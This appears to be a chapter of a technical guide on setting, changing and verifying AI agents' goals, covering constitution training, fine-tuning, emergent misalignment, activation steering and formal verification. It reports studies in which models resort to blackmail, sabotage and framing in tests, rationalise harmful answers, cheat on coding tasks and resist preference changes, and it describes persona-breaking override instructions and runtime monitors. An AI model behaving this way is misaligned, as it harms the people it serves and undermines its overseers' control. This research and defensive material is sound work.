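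Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared how well personas created by prompting and by training withstand attempts to break them. They gave three small open-weight models eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. They produced each persona in three ways: with a system prompt, by changing the model's internal activity, and by training on a constitution of about ten first-person statements. They then tried to break the personas by adding instructions to 500 ordinary prompts. They used eight different instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally, and a separate classifier judged which persona each answer expressed.

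The prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while the trained ones held up best on average. Another model judged the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but in only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. After an earlier round of training on a larger model's answers, the researchers trained each model on 12,000 transcripts per persona, in which it reflected on its character or talked to itself.

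A prompt can also override a goal that the developer wants to keep. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) told an OpenAI model to act as a careless medical adviser, and its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A model given extra training in traits such as honesty and caution fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt described a careful adviser. Training can thus make a goal harder to override with a prompt without making the model ignore prompts in general.

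### Further training on examples

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answers and training makes them more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To save memory and computation, developers often freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest kind of adapter, called rank-1, changes the whole table with only 8,192 numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

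Fine-tuning can change more than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the effect was, because nobody had picked those questions for their results. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

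*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this side effect, known as emergent misalignment, occurs across model families and sizes, and even with rank-1 adapters. It also cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. The damage also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer might be able to use this to decide where to test.

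Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the model learns to write like the kind of author the training examples suggest. On this view, insecure code with no legitimate reason given suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model then writes as that author on every subject. Others think the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these accounts on Qwen2.5-14B. It identified a persona-related pattern of internal activity that the model had before any fine-tuning. Removing this pattern from the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing it from the weight updates instead barely lowered the rate, to 26.6%. In this model, at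 least, fine-tuning seems to have brought out an existing disposition.

Narrow training can also have broad benefits. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on standard data with the same amount of computing, it did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gains, so the improvement depended on which traits were rewarded. The training also raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%.

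If the owner of the invoice agent trains it on thousands of quick approvals for unlisted suppliers, the agent might also become lax about forged invoices. The security-course result suggests that including the reason in the examples, such as a company rule that small purchases need no approval, could help prevent this. The owner would still have to repeat every old test, including those unrelated to suppliers.

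### Training on a written specification

Training examples cover only the situations somebody thought of, so developers also train models on the text of a specification, hoping the models will apply it in other situations. Anthropic treats its constitution as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with it.

The constitution is too short to train on alone, so developers typically have a language model write thousands of articles, stories and other documents about an AI that follows it. They train the new model on these as ordinary text, usually after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. They then train it on example conversations, and often use reinforcement learning in which a judge checks its answers against the constitution.

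*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the parts of this process. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this rate only to 15%, but training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%.

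Three million tokens of a different set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did as well as about 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios. The quality of the data also mattered. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted blackmail. In a smaller model, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the trained models answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", which the researchers take as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

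Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from the same month, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) deliberately looked for misaligned behaviour in simulations with frontier models from six companies that summer, and still found it.

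#### A charter against 164 examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well a written charter withstands contrary examples. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They trained one group of models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, and it never mentions price. They trained another group on text about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew.

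Both groups then learned the task from 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In some runs, the researchers replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. The final test used only cases where the two motives disagreed. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model:

| Motive in the documents | Examples that contradict it | Choices that follow it in the test |
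|---|---|---|
| Charter | None | 90% |
| Charter | 2% | 13% |
| Lowest price | None | 92% |
| Lowest price | 2% | 46% |

The 164 examples had so much influence partly because the other 98% fitted both motives, so training on them did nothing to preserve either. The result still shows that Anthropic's consistency requirement is hard to meet, since real training data contains many accidental conflicts with any specification. The charter-trained model also kept reciting and endorsing the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

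The models followed rules less reliably when the rules appeared only in the documents. In a further experiment, the example decisions followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully, even without having read the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied in 53% of cases if it had read the documents and in 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading the documents helped less when they described these two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Much of the documents' effect therefore seems to have come from the examples.

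The documents' effect also depended on the later training method. In another Gemma model, they increased charter-following by 34% when the model then learned the task from example decisions, but by only 8% when it learned through reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from one invented task and a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

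#### What later training leaves in place

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also reports a discouraging result. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that behave well. A second copy trained on text about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the models ranked in the expected order. On realistic chat and agent tests, the stories made no consistent difference, and the model trained on text about bad behaviour sometimes did better.

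This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding that the effects last. Anthropic used documents about a particular constitution and followed them with training that also rewarded harmlessness, so the later stages supported the earlier ones. OpenAI used more general stories and didn't follow them with training that reinforced them.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined the opposite case, in which later training rewards breaking the constitution. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses, and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could use them to measure how well the training had worked. After training on documents, example answers and a judge's scores, the model almost always picked the listed cheeses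 and American companies.

The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests at first and 82% after 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same level as the original by step 120. Rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts held them to 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm slowed down about as much, so the delay did not come specifically from that rule.

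The constitution affected the models' explanations more than their conduct. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring harmful answers near their level before this training.

Some other effects of the training lasted. When a separate experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on them, but on unrelated text tasks they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. The models' preference for the listed cheeses mostly lasted, but their preference for America often faded, even when the later training did not oppose it.

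Khursheed and colleagues also compared a constitution of bare rules with versions that gave reasons for them, and found little difference. Reasons had a large effect in Anthropic's experiments, but there the example answers contained the reasoning, whereas Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification in the constitution. One of their justifications derived every other rule from America's interests, which may be a poor test of whether good reasons help. They also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect.

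A specification may have a stronger effect if it is introduced earlier in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections based on a constitution to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. They compared models trained on these reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only at the end. The models with early exposure adhered better to the constitution and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Their advantage in those dilemmas was about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and about 19 at 3 billion, though the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. The models with late exposure were at least as good at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

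Those models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger ones. Early placement is also the most expensive option for an owner who wants to change an existing model's goal, because it means repeating pretraining from the start.

### Changing activity or weights directly

Developers can also intervene inside the network without retraining it. Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery. An automated process produces answers with and without the trait, records the network's internal activity for each, and subtracts the averages:

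v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of this vector while the model is writing:

new activity = activity + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. To monitor the trait, the program only measures how far the activity points in the direction of v. A developer can do this during fine-tuning to notice an unwanted trait as it develops.

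Steering takes effect at once, and setting α to zero removes it. It can repair some damage from training, but not necessarily all. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector from the original model, reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The steered model also scored well above the original on an honesty test, so steering overcorrected that trait while leaving about half of the misaligned answers.

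The strength of steering is hard to set. In the comparison by Maiya and colleagues, steered personas withstood attempts to break them much better than prompted ones in two of the three models, but did poorly in the third, Qwen. The steered models sometimes exaggerated the persona until their answers stopped making sense, and the judge found the trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

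Many rules also have no obvious vector. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) started with a list of 211 behaviours in Anthropic's constitution and, after removing duplicates, kept 66 that suited the method. It excluded any that a single answer could not display, such as rules that depend on using tools or on a long conversation, which are the ones that matter most for an agent.

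Vanderelst and Winfield made their helpful robot aggressive with one minus sign, and reversing the sign of the steering coefficient α can have a similar effect on a language model. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which describes a way to read and steer a model's priorities, warns that steering can weaken safeguards or favour harmful answers. The numbers that control steering therefore need the same protection as a goal file.

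A more lasting shortcut is to transfer a change in the weights from one model to another. Suppose a developer has a base model and a chat model that somebody trained from it. The developer can train the base model on a charter, subtract its old weights from its new ones, and add the difference to the chat model:

new chat weights = chat weights + (base weights after training − base weights before)

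Baines and colleagues used this method, which they call grafting, for their reinforcement-learning comparison. Grafting avoids repeating the chat training, but the charter had a weaker effect on the grafted model than on their other models, even when the grafted model learned the task from example decisions. Nobody can read the transferred numbers, so the only way to check the result is to test the model again.

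### Small changes and returning habits

In some of these experiments, a few examples changed a model drastically. Other research suggests that models tend to return to what they learned first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity.

One theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. A model has limited capacity, so the best overall compression favours the largest dataset. Training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset, roughly in inverse proportion to the older dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data therefore worsens roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

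To test whether a fine-tuned model tends to return to an earlier state, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower training loss, a measure of error, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated text is, so a lower value does not prove that the model was returning to an earlier state.

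In the other test, models were trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more examples in the first round started the second round better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was fast at first and then levelled off, and both effects were more pronounced in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

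Much of this is compatible with the finding that a little training can change a model greatly. If pretraining has left a model with many personas, including a malicious one, a small dataset may only need to make that persona more prominent. The Qwen experiment with the persona pattern supports this explanation. The dispatcher experiment fits it in part, because 164 examples moved the charter-trained model further than the price-trained one, and ordinary text contains many people looking for the lowest price but none following an invented charter.

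But the price-trained model also moved a long way towards a charter that it could not have learned in pretraining, and a return to pretrained behaviour does not obviously explain that. The film-review test cannot separate the two explanations either, because the negative examples pushed the models in the same direction as the supposed return. The theory also treats all the data as a single pool, so it does not account for order. In the dispatcher experiment, tens of thousands of late tokens had more effect than 190 million earlier ones, which suggests that the timing and form of the data can matter more than its volume.

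Researchers disagree more sharply about whether additional alignment training makes a model more or less stable. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the most heavily trained models lost their good behaviour fastest. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and found that a model trained in beneficial traits was more stable than a comparison model. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. On one of the medical tests, however, its score fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the comparison model's 0.35.

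Khursheed and colleagues' results have a similar pattern. Later training weakened the effects of earlier training more on the behaviour it directly opposed than on other behaviour. Ji and colleagues measured only the opposed behaviour, so they would have seen mainly the losses, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, the comparison model in the medical experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the stability could come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the beneficial traits.

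Elasticity is a statistical tendency and does not require a model to have a plan. There is also evidence that some models have acted to keep training from changing their preferences.

A developer who has changed a learned goal should therefore repeat the tests after every later training run, even one that only teaches mathematics or coding. The old weights are also worth keeping, because loading them restores the earlier model exactly, whereas training a model back towards its former behaviour can introduce new side effects.

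## Verifying an agent against its goal

An audit collects evidence about an agent's goal. Verification demands more, because it has to show by proof or exhaustive check that the agent satisfies a stated property. How much the result is worth depends on the property. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a book. The user might want proof of any of these claims:

- The goal in the program is the one the user stated.
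- Given its beliefs, the agent chooses its actions by that goal.
- The user will get the book.

An agent with the right goal can still fail to achieve it. An agent meant to buy a book for a user may have a faulty search routine that picks the option with the lowest score instead of the highest, or it may choose correctly at every step and fail because the shop has sold its last copy. Costantini's *Self-checking Logical Agents* defines the verification problem as deciding whether every run of a given agent in a given environment reaches a given property. In this example, that means deciding whether the user gets the book in every run, which requires a description of the environment as well as the agent.

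The form of the goal limits what anyone can prove:

| Form of the goal | It is the stated goal | The agent chooses by it | The agent will reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | By reading the code | By proof or exhaustive check, if the program is small enough | Only under assumptions about the world |
| Data-specified, as numbers or fixed options | By a check when the program loads the data | By one proof that covers all permitted values | Only under assumptions about the world |
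| Data-specified, as free text | By comparing the text with an approved copy | By testing, without proof | By testing, without proof |
| Derived by planning | By a proof about the planner | As for the parent goal | Only under assumptions about the world |
| Derived by training | There is no written goal to compare | By proofs about the outputs of fairly small networks | Only for small controllers in a mathematical model of their surroundings |

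### Searching every state, or proving without a search

A state is a complete snapshot of a program and its surroundings. A model checker is a tool that starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step until it finds no new states. If the property being checked fails in any state, the tool can report the steps that led to it. A 5-by-5 grid world with one agent, one rock and one diamond has at most 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements, which a computer can check quickly. A 20-by-20 board with one agent, five rocks and five diamonds has about 2.5 × 10²⁴, far too many to check. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

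A program proof reasons from the text of the program, so it can cover any number of states. But it often needs human help, as Costantini (2020) points out in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*.

Both methods can establish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "The agent never pushes a rock into the goal area" is a safety property, and "a diamond eventually reaches the goal area" is a liveness property.

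### Proving that the shopping agent finishes

De Boer and colleagues prove a liveness property of the GOAL agent that has four rules and a goal to buy two books. If the agent starts on its home page with neither book in the cart, it will eventually believe that it has bought both.

The proof describes each action by what is true before and after it, written {before} action {after}. It then follows the agent through seven stages. From the home page, the agent goes to the shop's main page, opens the page of one of the books, and puts that book in the cart. It returns to the main page with the first book either paid for or still in the cart. It then opens the second book's page, puts that book in the cart, and ends having bought both books.

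Each stage requires proof that every rule either preserves the current situation or leads to the next one, and that at least one rule leads to the next one. On the home page, for example, three of the four rules do nothing because they require a different page, and the fourth takes the agent to the shop. De Boer and colleagues work out this first stage and leave the details of the others to the reader.

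The program doesn't determine which book the agent looks for first, or whether it pays once or twice. The proof covers all these possibilities without listing them. It also doesn't depend on the titles, so it works for any two books that meet the same assumptions.

One assumption is fairness, meaning that the system running the agent never ignores a usable rule forever. Without it, the system could keep trying the search rule on the home page, where that rule does nothing, and the agent would never reach the shop. The programmer also has to state what each action changes and leaves alone, for example that paying buys everything in the cart and that moving between pages doesn't empty it. If a real shop clears its carts after ten minutes, the second statement is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

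Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion is about what the agent believes. Showing that the user owns the books also requires assuming that the agent's beliefs about its purchases are correct.

### Checking a satellite's choices

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* uses model checking to verify larger BDI agents. Its tool, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program in a special version of Java. Wherever the program could receive different information, the tool tries one possibility, then backs up and tries the others.

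Each time the agent acts, the tool explores every combination of perceptions it might receive, drawn from those the researchers included, without simulating the physical world. The researchers therefore prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, or never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They argue that a guarantee about the real world would depend on assumptions built into a model of it, where users might never see them. A guarantee about the agent's choices lets the researchers state those assumptions separately.

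One of their agents keeps a satellite in formation. It requests a plan for reaching its position, carries out the plan, and switches to a second fuel line if a thruster breaks. These are three of the checks, which ran on a laptop:

| Property | Failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and carrying out the plan succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
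| The same, if switching fuel lines also repairs the thruster | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | All three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The researchers could not check the repair property with all three thrusters, because the search became too large. They also checked an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, but assumed that nobody sends it false or corrupted messages.

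Model checking found situations that the satellite agent's program did not handle, even though the team had already tested the agent in simulation and on physical hardware. In one, a thruster broke again after a successful repair.

A proof about an agent's choices can also become part of a proof about outcomes. In another example, a robot searches a 3-by-3 grid for a buried person. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still, it follows that the robot will find the person. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

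A car's cruise control was verified with the same division of labour. Other researchers had already proved that a formula for the distance between cars prevents collisions. The model checker then proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The proof doesn't cover the sensor's measurements, so a faulty sensor could still make the verified agent accelerate towards the car in front.

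### A verified rescuer that often fails

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used the same tool to verify a robot's ethical layer. The layer predicts the outcome of each available action and removes the ethically worse ones, and the robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its destination. This design predates the helpful robot that Vanderelst and Winfield turned aggressive by changing one line. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers verified the earlier system rather than the later one, and that they first converted its numerical scoring into logical comparisons. The proof therefore applies to the rewritten version, not to the code that ran on the original robots.

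In the rewritten version, the layer first keeps the actions that are best for humans, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot. The test world was a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could save a human by getting in the way.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human in danger. It did prove the weaker property that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the robot never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

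In a probabilistic check of the same program, the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell into it about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always takes it to a far corner, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The grid is much cruder than the original experiment, so the figure is weak evidence about physical robots, but it shows how often an agent can fail to protect someone even though its choices satisfy the verified property.

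Dennis and colleagues also checked the ethical layer on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the layer selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, every other action would do so too.

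This result depends on there being only one human. The layer adds up the harm to everyone of the same type, and the original design suggests a severity of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. Collisions with three humans would therefore count as 12, so the layer would let one human fall to avoid them. Model checking can't show whether the designers want that. To test whether the priorities are right, other researchers have proposed an "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as comparing a machine's choices with those of an ethicist.

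### Nine goals and one proof

These agents had goals or priorities that stayed the same during the check. If the goal is in a file, the owner can edit it after the proof, and repeating the proof after every edit would remove much of the benefit of using a file. For the grid-world program, a simple check can replace a new proof.

Suppose goal.txt contains two numbers, a for diamonds and b for rocks, and each can only be −1, 0 or 1, which allows nine goals. The owner wants to verify that the agent never brings a rock into the goal area. One diamond and one rock start outside the area, and the agent can push either in without touching the other and has enough time to push in both. The search routine examines every possible plan and picks one with the highest total.

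If b = −1, the agent loses a point for each step the rock is in the goal area. The rock is never in the way, so bringing it in can't help with the diamond, and the best plan leaves it out. The property therefore holds whether a is −1, 0 or 1. If b = 1, the agent gains a point for each such step, so every best plan brings the rock in and the property fails for all three values of a.

If b = 0, the rock doesn't affect the score, so plans that push it in can tie for the highest score with plans that don't. Whether the property holds then depends on how the search routine breaks ties. A routine that breaks ties in favor of standing still will probably leave the rock alone, while one that chooses at random will sometimes push it in. Someone has to read the tie-breaking code to settle these three cases.

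The owner can therefore prove the property once for b = −1 and have the program check the number whenever it loads the file:

```
a, b = read_numbers("goal.txt")
if b != -1:
    stop("The proof does not cover this goal")
```

The proof uses only the fact that b is negative, so it also covers goals with any other negative value, such as −2 or −0.5, and the program could safely accept them. A new search routine would still require a new proof.

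The proof also needs the condition on the layout. Suppose that a rock blocks the only corridor to the goal area, two diamonds lie behind it, and the run lasts 20 steps. With the intended goal of a = 1 and b = −1, the agent could push the rock in at step 4 and deliver the diamonds at steps 8 and 12. If it can't get the rock out again, the rock loses 17 points and the diamonds earn 13 + 9 = 22. The total is 5, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so an agent with the intended goal brings in the rock. The program therefore has to check the map as well as b before it can rely on the proof.

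Passing the check also doesn't mean the file contains the intended goal. With a = −1 and b = −1, the agent never brings in a rock, but it never delivers a diamond either. An owner who wants one exact goal should check both numbers.

### Why free text allows no such list

Nobody can write an equivalent check for the meaning of SOUL.md, because nobody has rules for deducing an agent's next action from a sentence in that file. The proof for negative b works because a reader can follow b from the file to the choice of a plan. The number of possible texts is not the main obstacle, since that proof already covers infinitely many numbers.

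An agent is also hard to verify against its goal when the meaning of the goal's words depends on context. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) give the example of a "busy intersection", which means something different at rush hour and at 2 a.m., or in a city and a small town. A model can judge whether the description fits, but it can be wrong. Barke and Murali know of no well-developed formal way to record how such concepts relate to each other, for instance that rotten food is not safe to eat.

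The program can still verify which text it loads. It can compare a hash of SOUL.md with the hash of the version a reviewer approved, and refuse to start if they differ. Evidence about what the agent does with the approved text has to come from tests. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, the owner can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to invoices like the ones in the test, and someone who forges invoices will look for unusual ones that the agent handles badly.

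Barke and Murali also propose checking prompts, tools and policies against each other before the agent runs. For example, a prompt may instruct an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can report whether the customer has returned the item. A check could find this gap without predicting what the model will do.

### What tools can prove about a network

A trained network has no line of code that states its goal, but it is a mathematical function, so a tool can try to prove that certain inputs never produce certain outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between such tools, in which each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem is to prove that an image classifier gives the same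 answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

There are infinitely many such images, so the tools calculate bounds on the outputs. A network with one input, x, and two internal units is enough to show how:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and someone wants to prove that the output is never below 0.5. The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these bounds allow an output as low as 1 − 1 = 0. They are too loose because both units rise together, which keeps the true output at 1. If the tool splits the range of x at 0.5, the lowest possible output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in the upper half, which completes the proof.

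Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation, since halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces more than a billion pieces. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also splits the problem, but it uses bounds that account for how units depend on the inputs. In this example, those bounds would give the exact output without a split.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, including these:

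| Task | Parameters (roughly, weights) | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

The tools attempt proofs on networks of these sizes, but an attempt can run out of time. The 18 problems for VGGNet16 had an average time limit of 20 minutes. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model behind the main AuditBench agents, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and about 900,000 times as many as the transformers that classify images, which are closer to it in design.

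Even a much faster tool would need a formally stated property to prove. "The output for this class stays above the others" can be written as inequalities about one use of the network, whereas "the agent pursues diamonds" describes what happens over many uses, in surroundings that change with each move. Tools can already verify some properties that span many uses, for small controllers. One entrant, CORA, can combine a network with equations for a car's motion and check whether the car keeps a safe distance over time. The competition's new format can also express properties that involve several uses of one network. But nobody has written inequalities that define a helpful answer or an honest invoice.

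A verification tool can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. But the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so an incorrect proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding makes errors harder to confirm, because a counterexample close to the limit may count as valid on one computer and not on another. An AI coding agent did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, so its users have another reason to check its results independently.

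A learned policy in a small enough world can be verified without these tools. Someone can run the trained grid-world network on all 13,800 arrangements of the 5-by-5 board, record its moves and check whether any sequence of them brings in a rock. This would completely verify that property on that board, without any understanding of the weights. It wouldn't identify the goal, since many different goals fit the same behaviour.

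### Checks while the agent runs

If nobody can prove in advance what an agent will do, a program can check its actions as they happen. Costantini argues that logical agents that learn or form new objectives also need this checking, because they may no longer match the version verified before release.

Costantini's agents check themselves, at a chosen frequency, against constraints that the designer writes. Each constraint applies within a stated period and can specify a repair. For example, an invoice agent might have to pay or query every invoice within 30 days and alert the accounts department if it misses the deadline. The agent checks only the properties that the designer has specified. An agent that checks its total spending once an hour can also overspend for most of an hour before it detects the problem.

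For language-model agents, the harness can run the check before each action. Barke and Murali describe a monitor for an agent that handles refunds. When the agent tries to refund $127 for an order the customer has not yet returned, the monitor finds no confirmed return in its record of the session and blocks the refund. The agent then asks about the return instead. A monitor can also track totals across a session, since an agent limited to 1,000 per payment could otherwise spend 50,000 in 50 payments.

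Such rules apply to a log of events, so the result depends heavily on what the log contains. Barke and Murali imagine an agent that is allowed to reply to an e-mail after reading it. If the agent reads the message, leaks a password and then replies, it has followed the rule, which covers only reading and replying. A stricter design forbids every action that the rules do not explicitly allow.

The same run can also produce different logs. Suppose an agent must release a file before anyone else may use it, and it delegates work on the file to a sub-agent. Judged by the log, the agents followed the rule if the release appears before the sub-agent starts, and broke it if the release appears after the sub-agent finishes.

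Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, built a harness that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host program authorises, and keeps a record that people can inspect. They state that it provides no formal guarantee of safety. A guarantee is possible for a narrow rule, though, because the code that enforces it can be short:

```
def pay(supplier, amount):
    if supplier in approved and amount <= 1000:
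        send(supplier, amount)
```

If this is the only way for the agent to send money, no single payment can exceed 1,000 or go to an unlisted supplier. The proof assumes that the model could make any request, much as the satellite check assumed that the sensors could report anything, so it holds for a model of any size. It fails if the agent can also reach the bank through a web browser or edit the list of approved suppliers.

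The proof holds for any model, so it gives no evidence about the goal of the one in use. Payments would stay within the limit whether the model checked each invoice carefully, approved invoices at random, tried to enrich a favourite supplier on the list or never paid anyone. A deadline lets the monitor detect overdue invoices, but blocking payments can't make the agent pay the right invoices.

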